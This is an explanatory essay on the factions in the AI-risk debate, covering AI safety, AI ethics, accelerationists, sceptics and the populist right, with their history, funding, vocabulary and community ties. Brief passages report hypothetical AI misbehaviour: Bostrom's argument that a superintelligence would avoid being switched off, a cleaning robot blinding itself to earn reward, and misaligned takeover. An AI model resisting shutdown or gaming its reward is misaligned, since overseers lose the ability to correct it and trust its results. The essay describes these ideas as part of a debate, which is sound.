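# Factions and group identity in the debate over AI risk

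## Who are the factions, and what does each one want?

In the debate over AI risk, researchers, executives, politicians, activists and many bloggers disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence is and what, if anything, governments and companies should do about it. Much of the debate is about AI existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some participants consider this the most urgent problem in the world, while others consider it a fantasy or a distraction from harm that AI already does. Many belong to camps with their own forums, funders and names for their opponents.

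In September 2026 three news organisations published guides to the sides in the AI risk debate, and the guides differ even on how many sides there are. NPR published McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), which stations such as Texas Public Radio also carried. AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) ran in outlets including Digital Journal and Africanews. The third guide was The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

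### Existential risk and p(doom)

AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The basic worry is how they would keep it on humanity's side if they succeed. Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, calls this problem by its usual name, alignment.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) broke the forecast behind the worry into three claims: AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), this loop will quickly yield superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. A person can accept all three and still expect a wonderful outcome, so agreeing with the forecast does not by itself place someone in a faction.

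People in the field often express their fear as a number, p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe. Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist podcaster who expects recursive self-improvement within a year, is at the bottom of the range. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the debate host Liron Shapira reports that Narayanan told him his p(doom) for 2050 was "literally zero". The economist Noah Smith gave Shapira 0.1% in another debate. Donnelly, in *Could the AI arms race realistically put humanity at risk?*, collected higher figures: around 20% from Elon Musk, 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, who has at times hinted at something closer to 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is close to certain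 of catastrophe if someone builds superhuman AI. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI cited a median of about 10% for AI researchers at large, from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) reported the same median for the group's 2022 survey. It also reported that AI Impacts had received support from four organisations with ties to effective altruism, a movement that worries a great deal about AI, though this does not make the median wrong.

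These numbers are less comparable than they look. Amodei was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Musk was partly deferring to Hinton. Prakash Narayanan said zero, but he also gave a 5% chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by 2050, which many people would count as doom.

### The concerned

The concerned are people who think AI existential risk is substantial. Their research community is called AI safety. It overlaps with the rationalist community, which is centered on the forum LessWrong, and with effective altruism (EA), whose members try to use evidence and argument to do the most good. EA donors pay for much of the AI safety research. The concerned broadly agree on what the problem is but disagree about how to address it.

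Some of them work inside AI companies because they think careful people should be at the forefront of AI development. Amodei, the best known of these, published a 3,800-word plan in September 2026 for slowing AI development worldwide, while his company, Anthropic, remained one of the leading developers. AFP noted that critics call his stance hypocritical.

Others want AI development to stop. MIRI has proposed an international agreement under which the United States and China would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. The campaign group ControlAI wants a British law against superintelligent AI. Both summaries come from Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece whose author regards such controls as tyranny.

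Many people who worry about AI risk belong to neither wing. Hinton, who used to work at Google, now warns about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s.

The AI safety community grew more worried in the autumn. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry", and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Most of the community still thought such extremes were a few years away. The most influential new evidence was a 5 November report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's researchers concluded that AI progress at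 Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models themselves. Outsiders have reason to treat the twofold figure as tentative, because Anthropic redacted the most important data, and OpenAI, which released richer data on its own models, found only a small acceleration.

A new division opened at about the same time. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently and preferred this to everyone dying. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, reported that many people there saw it as one of the better outcomes. Critics now call this attitude "handoverism". According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, which relayed reporting by Axios, unnamed sources attributed a similar attitude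 to a group of Anthropic employees around Amodei. Anthropic disputed this and said it trains its AI system, Claude, to preserve human control. Anthropic's rivals stand to gain from the story, but the objection to a handover now comes from people who build AI as well as from people who want it stopped.

### AI ethics

AI ethics researchers study present harms, including problems of bias, injustice, labour and accountability. McQue lists facial recognition and job-application software that perpetuate old prejudices, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers, the environmental cost of data centres, and the concentration of power in technology companies. The best known of these researchers is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Others include Abeba Birhane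 and Deborah Raji.

Gebru, like Amodei, has called for a slower AI industry, but for different reasons. Many ethicists think warnings of an AI apocalypse overstate what the technology can do and so help companies market it, as ITPro Today reported. Some add that the technology is not inevitable, and that a fixation on its powers lets companies escape blame for bad medical advice or breaches of privacy. They want companies to be held accountable for what their products do today.

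### Accelerationists, the technology right and the populist right

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible. The purest form of this view is "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded under the name "Beff Jezos". Their case is moral as well as commercial. They argue that AI will save lives and, in the version Prospect reported, that people alive today therefore owe it to future generations to speed up. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics", the concerns of the two research communities, among the enemies.

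The technology right also wants AI developed quickly, but adds a nationalist argument that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Andreessen and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, speak for this faction. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia at the time of the September guides, made a similar case for light regulation.

The populist right takes the opposite position, which puts it at odds with much of its own party. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson warn about lost jobs, child safety, the political power of technology firms and threats to religious and traditional values. Senator Josh Hawley has co-sponsored a bill that would let people sue when an AI system causes harm. In September Bannon appeared alongside the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a permanent ban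 on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon asked for a slower pace, a national regulator and a complete end to China's access to American AI.

### Sceptics

Sceptics think the existential risk from AI is very small, or too speculative to guide action. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, calls the fear of an AI takeover overblown. According to TVW, he named "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger.

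The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave sceptics their most developed position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous effects. They reject the habit, in both utopian and dystopian forecasts, of treating AI as something like a separate species. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

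The position does not rule out regulation either. In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI now does, and some readers took it as evidence of an intelligence explosion. Arvind Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of automating a whole process, let alone speeding up progress. He cited software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but firms still need engineers and the gains for users remain unclear. He did consider fully closed-loop self-improvement a real threat to human control, and thought regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

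### Three maps of one argument

The three guides of September 2026 appeared within about two weeks, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. McQue, writing for NPR, described six camps: effective accelerationists grouped with the technology right, the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethics, and AI as a normal technology. AFP described three: "doomers", accelerationists and a cautious middle. The New York Times sorted executives into those who would slow down, those who would speed up, those in the middle and those who had shifted. It divided politicians by whether they would regulate.

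| | McQue, for NPR | AFP | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | effective altruists | "doomers" | slow down |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | effective altruists | "doomers" | absent |
| Geoffrey Hinton | safetyists | "doomers" | absent |
| Timnit Gebru | AI ethics | absent | absent |
| Steve Bannon | populist right | absent | absent |
| David Sacks | technology right | accelerationists | speed up |

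Only Sacks keeps roughly the same place in every grouping. The groupings differ because the outlets sorted people in different ways. AFP and the Times sorted them by how fast they think AI should go, and an ethicist who studies biased hiring software has no obvious place on that scale. The Times also included only people who build AI, fund it or make policy, so Amodei is the only executive it lists under "slow down". McQue sorted by ideas and found more camps, though the boundaries between them are not strict. She separates effective altruists, who provide the money, from safetyists, who do the research and campaigning, but puts Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, with the altruists.

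AFP groups LeCun with the accelerationists because he dismisses the danger, but someone can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe without wanting faster development. AFP describes Sam Altman of OpenAI as cautious, the Times says he has "shifted," and Donnelly describes him as one of the most influential technology optimists.

Other accounts divide the factions differently. In 2023, ITPro Today listed four groups, with AI safety and "AI doomers" as separate entries and no populist right. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, described three camps among American conservatives alone.

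### Chosen names and insults

Effective altruists and effective accelerationists both chose their own names. "Effective accelerationist" began as a deliberate parody of "effective altruist", according to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*. "AI as normal technology" is the title of an essay, and its authors later gave their newsletter the same name.

"Doomer" is mostly an insult. Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and accelerationists of a doomsday "cult". The word's meaning also varies. ITPro Today used it only for people who think a sufficiently powerful AI would certainly kill everyone, AFP applied it to Amodei, who builds AI, and Dossier used it for both Anthropic's friends and its fiercest critics. "Handoverism" is also an opponents' term. In early December, thezvi noted in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, a senior researcher at Anthropic,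 had disavowed it. TESCREAL is a critics' label too. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres devised the acronym for a group of futurist ideologies that they say share one origin.

Several sides want to claim the term "AI safety", which once covered practical matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently. By November 2026, Mother Jones judged that nonprofits worried mainly about existential risk had nearly monopolised the term. The American Conservative uses "sceptic" for religious and populist conservatives who distrust AI, but in the existential-risk debate the word means people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

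### Opinion, community and identity

The word "faction" can refer to people who share an opinion, a community or an identity, and people who share one may not share the others. An opinion is an answer to a question, such as how likely extinction is or whether Congress should order a pause. A community is the people someone works with, reads, funds and marries. An identity is a membership that a person defends as part of who they are, so an attack on the group feels like an attack on them. Surveys can measure opinions, and funding or co-authorship records can trace communities. Identity is harder to measure because it shows mainly when loyalty conflicts with evidence.

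The AI safety world is a community with close personal ties, though these ties don't show whether its opinions are true. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano. Holden Karnofsky, who founded a large EA funder and now works at Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

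People can also leave a faction without changing their opinions. Prakash Narayanan once had e/acc in his online profile and then decided that the movement was not for him, but he remained as optimistic as before.

The clearest case of many communities sharing one opinion came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its safety reputation to court investors. Its signatories included Soares of MIRI, Verdon of e/acc, the AI ethics figure Rumman Chowdhury, Torres, and Tim Estes, who chairs a socially conservative AI policy group. *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organiser, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". The old labels remained in use. Torres signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL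 Activist", and Dossier described the statement as the work of "prominent AI doomers", although the founder of e/acc had signed it.

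## How did the factions form?

Some of the people who most fear superintelligence and some who are most eager for it used to argue on the mailing list of the Extropians, a 1990s group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. According to *A double feature on the Extropians*, the group was techno-optimist and libertarian, and its prominent members included Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI ethics began separately, with researchers and journalists who found that software already in use treated people unfairly.

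### From the Extropians to a research field

Max More recalls in Roots of Progress that he and another graduate student started the Extropy Institute, which ran the mailing list, with no money. In September 1998 the list's members spent two weeks debating the "singularity", the novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict. Yudkowsky took part in the debate. The surviving posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) start with the question of whether people could understand the beings that came after them.

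In 2000, Yudkowsky was still enthusiastic about superintelligence. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his "Plan to Singularity" to 1 January of that year, the first email on his SL4 mailing list to February, and the founding of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, to July. The institute's original purpose was to bring about superintelligence sooner. Within a few years, Yudkowsky had decided that a superintelligence would not necessarily share human morality and that building one carelessly would be a disaster.

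SL4 stood for "Shock Level Four", the most startling grade of future technology. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by an early member, describes arguments on the list about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a human mind can, would be safe by default. Yudkowsky said it would not, and the member eventually agreed. But Yudkowsky found that his volunteers reasoned too badly to help him. After an exasperating exchange with this member, he wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. He later wrote about biases and clear thinking on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and then on LessWrong, which opened in 2009. By this account, the rationalist community began partly as a way to teach people who wanted to work on AI to reason better.

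Effective altruists joined later. The same member heard of EA after moving to Berkeley, watched it "eat AI safety", and accepted the label after a year or so. Some people in EA, such as guneyulasturker on the movement's forum, say that AI safety emerged from the EA community, but the Singularity Institute is about a decade older than the name "effective altruism". EA did turn a small circle into a field, though, by supplying money, career advice and recruits.

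Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the worry an academic form. He argued that a machine far cleverer than people would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off whatever its final goal was, so its makers would have to get the goal right beforehand. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", with Dario Amodei as lead author, treated the worry as a set of engineering problems. Its examples included how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in its way, or from earning its reward by disabling its vision so that it sees no mess. Researchers could work on such problems with the systems they already had. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre for this work at Berkeley that year, but much of the field grew up outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers escaped academia's drawbacks this way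 but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

### From biased software to a dispute at Google

AI ethics had different origins. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces it to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. In 2016 ProPublica found that software used in American courts to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

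Buolamwini and Gebru presented this at a new conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT. Another conference, on AI, ethics and society (AIES), met for the first time that same month. AI ethics researchers now had places to publish and saw each other every year.

The field gained a grievance in December 2020, when Gebru left Google after a dispute over a paper. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others, argued that large language models string words together by probability without understanding them, absorb the prejudices of their training text, and use a great deal of energy. Google managers wanted Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google names off it. She refused unless the company met certain conditions, and it then told her it accepted her resignation. She says Google fired her, and Fortune (2023) also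 says so, partly because of the paper. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where no technology company could overrule her.

Bristow and colleagues report that many ethicists concluded from such episodes that companies punished people for pointing out harm and then invested in the other camp's worries. By 2022 outsiders could see the hostility. In August, Piper (2022) called the factions deeply divided in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, although she thought they were often working on similar problems. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts a talk that November, before ChatGPT's release, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was newly on leave at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant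 nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

### The accelerationists organise

Effective accelerationism appeared on Twitter in 2022. At first it consisted largely of pseudonymous accounts, manifestos and jokes at the expense of effective altruists. It probably benefited that November from the release of ChatGPT and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which disgraced its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. The movement gained a respectable ally in October 2023, when Andreessen published his manifesto. In December a journalist revealed that "Beff Jezos" was Verdon.

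Before the movement began, More, the Extropian, had long made the same argument by promoting a "Proactionary Principle" against the precautionary principle, which asks innovators to show that a new technology is safe. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports a recent debate between More, Yudkowsky and other veterans of the list, in which several participants said the existential risk was failing to build AI. They favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards over what they saw as Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. Gebru and Torres emphasise this common ancestry in their TESCREAL thesis. That ancestry shows that people can start from the same hopes and end up on opposite sides, but the resemblance between More's ideas and Verdon's is not evidence that Verdon got his from More.

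### The pause letter and the reply

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to publicly and verifiably pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might become important "at some point", and added, "That point is now." The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

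Critics objected to the letter for different reasons. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in a tweet quoted by Fortune that a government pause on technology it did not understand would be "awful innovation policy". ITPro Today reported that some people suspected Musk of wanting time to catch up. Yudkowsky thought the letter was too weak to sign. He wrote in TIME that stopping AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) treated his article as a separate position from the letter. It also noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed.

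The angriest response came from people FLI's letter had cited, including Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Mitchell told Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and that the letter took "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Bender said the letter added to the hype it claimed to warn about.

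On 31 March the paper's authors replied jointly through DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. They mainly objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. They listed three harms already happening: companies exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media spreading, and power concentrating in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected, including gig workers, immigrants and artists, to have a say.

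The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. FLI and the DAIR authors both wanted regulation, both thought "unelected tech leaders" should not decide, and both denied that companies had to race. The reply's claim that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" is too strong, since the letter's watermarking proposal was aimed at one of the three harms the reply listed. But the DAIR authors could fairly object to being cited in support of a view of AI they had spent years attacking.

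They also criticised FLI itself, describing it as a "longtermist" organisation. They called longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. On this view, a reader who agreed with the letter was supporting a suspect movement as well as being mistaken about AI. Some people concerned about AI risk answered in kind. Bristow and colleagues, who collected complaints from both sides, found the concerned dismissing ethicists' work as "pet issues" and ethicists dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect". They think the two sides mostly disagree about whether AI could escape human control at all, and that people who had seldom met found it easy to assume bad faith.

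### From the extinction statement to SB 1047

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman had not signed the pause letter, but this statement made no specific demands of his company. For the concerned it was a breakthrough, because it made their fear harder to dismiss as a fringe view. Ethicists had some reason to see it as confirmation that companies benefit from talk of how dangerously powerful their products are. By September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described "battles among deeply divided factions" beneath almost every public declaration on AI.

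In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Prospect presented the affair as an apparent contest between "doomers" on the board and accelerationists. The directors may have cared about candour because they cared about safety, but a dispute over honesty does not fit neatly into a disagreement about extinction. *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) studies X and LinkedIn during these days because users were posting frantically about AI's promises and pitfalls in general as well as about Altman. Accelerationists could now point to safety-minded directors who had nearly destroyed a company, while people worried about AI risk had seen a nonprofit board fail to remove the man it was supposed to oversee.

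In February 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers who neglected these duties if a catastrophe followed. People who had exchanged insults about p(doom) for years now lobbied against each other over the bill, with much more money at stake. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's venture capital firm opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made many of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

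### How AI safety recruits and keeps its members

Events can explain why people picked sides, but they explain less about how a camp keeps growing. "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in the journal *First Monday*, offers an explanation for AI safety. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had kept meeting members of the tight-knit AI safety community as a graduate student at Berkeley, and wanted to know how Bankman-Fried's money would change it. She had half expected the community to dissolve within a year, but it grew, even though his fund collapsed with FTX.

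Ahmed and her colleagues call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace three ideas that hold it together (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself) and examine four ways they think members pass these ideas on. A summary by Princeton CITP, the research centre where Ahmed worked, lists the four as web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. The researchers imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. At each step, the student's friends, job and beliefs become harder to separate.

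Forums help determine who joins a faction. On LessWrong, according to *From paperclips to bombs*, moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and established members' votes count for more. Of the users whose details it reports, 56.5% work in computing and 67.1% are atheists. Moderation keeps out a lot of rubbish, but it may also keep out people who would have objected. Recruitment is also an open aim. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* covers efforts at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" the field. The usual reasoning is that if I bring in two people like me, I have doubled my impact. *Now what*, by a sympathetic insider, calls this a "pyramid scheme argument" because nobody does the work if everyone reasons this way.

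Forecasts give members a sense of how urgent the work is, and funders a reason to pay for it. Research then circulates on the forums, often without peer review. Prizes are the weakest evidence of a closed loop, because they attract outsiders. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. It received 135 entries and gave first prizes of $50,000 (Schukraft, 2023). The contest kept people talking about a subject the funder had chosen, but a group that only wanted its beliefs repeated would be unlikely to pay outsiders to argue against them.

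Ahmed also told Hendrix that some computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund without asking what it was for. She said she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to play down links to EA. She gave no count of either, so her account doesn't show how common these practices were.

The paper describes one community and leaves out AI ethics by design. Without a comparison, it cannot show that AI safety is any more self-reinforcing than other young fields. Explaining how people come to a belief also doesn't settle whether the belief is true. Medical students, for example, also read set books, make friends at work and compete for prizes, and this doesn't make what they learn false.

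### Do the other factions work the same way?

AI ethics has some of the same practices, as the issue of First Monday that carried Ahmed's paper shows. Jenna Burrell, who edited it with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that she knew of papers about power in AI that no conference would take. She asked around for more, found a willing journal, and had the contributors review each other's work. Metcalf, a little proud of this, called it "supportive peer review". He said earlier reviewers had objected that the papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. The editors may well be right that computer scientists dislike hearing about power, but people who felt shut out by mainstream academia had still built their own outlet and reviewed one another in it, which is very close to what critics complain of in AI safety.

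The similarity has limits. FAccT and AIES are academic conferences run through the usual professional societies, and many ethicists have ordinary university jobs. Ethicists do little forecasting, since they commonly object to putting probabilities on catastrophes. Metcalf thought his side lacked the money, attention and coherence of its opponents. AI ethics therefore has shared publications and friendships but a weaker recruiting system.

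The evidence about accelerationists is thinner. They have a forum, X, and an easy way to show membership, since anyone can add "e/acc" to their name and later remove it. They have little research of their own and no obvious equivalent of the career adviser, though they may not need one because the ordinary job market already pays people very well to build AI quickly.

### Building AI carefully, or stopping it

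People concerned about AI risk were meanwhile dividing among themselves, a split that goes back to the founding of the AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was motivated in large part by AI safety. OpenAI's founders gave safety as a main reason for starting it in 2015. Amodei and others left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was too careless. Yudkowsky now wants such companies stopped, but Torres, in the interview with Hendrix, credits him with an integral part in getting DeepMind founded and funded.

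The most detailed criticism of this history from inside the field is *What just happened?*, by an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. It begins with Paul Christiano, who argued that AGI might come from ordinary deep learning, without any new theory of intelligence, so researchers could start working on its safety straight away. At OpenAI he, Amodei and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Amodei also pushed to scale up the company's language models, arguing in part that safety research needed stronger models. Both lines of work led to ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

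Builders argued that this need not be harmful. If software progress stalled while chips kept improving, whoever finally had the missing idea could run it on a vast stock of hardware at once, and the jump in ability could be too sudden to control. Using up the easy improvements early would make later progress more gradual. According to the critique, this "overhang" argument became an excuse, because people could assume that whichever ingredient of AI progress they wanted to speed up, some other ingredient would hold things back.

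Christiano disputes part of this history because he thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had just trained it to copy good conversations. The critic replies with OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. That is good evidence that RLHF made models more pleasant to use, but little evidence of how much later the boom would have come without RLHF. The critic also admits to not being confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

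By November 2022 the two branches had half-serious names, "Orthodox" and "Reform", which Aaronson borrowed from Judaism in *Reform AI Alignment*. The Orthodox, close to Yudkowsky, tended to think that a few elite engineers would decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, and that almost every other issue was therefore insignificant. Aaronson counted himself and a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies as Reform.

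Interviews from soon afterwards show how far the disagreement had gone. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research group FAR AI published in 2024, is based on conversations with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each of them roughly the same questions about what human-level AI would look like, how it could lead to catastrophe, what might prevent this and what mistakes the field had made.

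| View | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI taking over is a plausible route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| AI development should slow down in some way | 3 | 1 |
| Campaigning for a pause is a good idea | 1 | 3 |

Most people missing from a row did not raise the point, so the numbers are minimums rather than poll results. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion, which would exaggerate disagreement. But nobody from MIRI was available, so the most pessimistic wing was missing and the full range was probably wider.

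Nora Belrose opposed a pause in AI development because she thought safety researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models while other research moved to places with looser rules. She put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and worried more about a permanent concentration of wealth and power, which she put at about 5%. Alex Turner would have preferred slower AI development, but thought the pause proposals were a panicked response to baseless theories. Ben Cottier wanted more time because he doubted anyone would find a good way to align AI soon. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, thought her colleagues relied too much on back-room deals and too little on the public.

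Five of the 17 thought the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably a bad thing. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about the climate had started the three largest oil companies, you might suspect that something was going wrong. Eight found AI safety too insular, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders. These criticisms from inside the community are close to Ahmed's. Her four mechanisms had evidently not made everyone think alike, though they had given people who disagreed the same forums to argue on.

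Some of the disagreement was about culture. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defended his criticism of the activists by saying that he too wanted slower AI development and that there was "much more disagreement on vibes and culture" than on substance. *AI discourse analyzed*, which looked at the debate from outside, used AI to summarise the views of about 740 accounts on X and sort them into five clusters, including a "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and a separate group of "High P(doom)ers". Software wrote the summaries and drew the boundaries, so the clusters are a rough guide at best.

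The people who wanted to stop AI development became better organised after 2023. Groups such as PauseAI held street protests. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first "responsible scaling policy", which promised stricter safeguards as its models grew more capable. The British company Conjecture responded by attacking such policies for not going far enough. In the FAR AI interviews Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, called Conjecture's criticism bad outreach. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

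*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose what a system ends up wanting. In their view, a superhuman system that wanted even slightly the wrong things would defeat humanity, and there would be no second attempt. If they are right, a careful company using today's methods is about as dangerous as a careless one, and Anthropic's strategy fails. Amodei's side expects to learn how to control stronger models by studying each generation as it arrives, and fears that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will continue.

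## How separate are AI safety and AI ethics research?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly don't argue with each other, whereas people who want to build AI carefully do argue with people who want to stop it, often on the same forums. By 2022 outsiders were describing safety and ethics as hostile camps, but their evidence was largely public disputes, which are a poor guide to how thousands of researchers work day to day. Two teams have since measured the gap more systematically. One looked at who writes papers with whom, and the other at how often researchers in one field discuss the other.

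### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at 12 computer science venues between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES and a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

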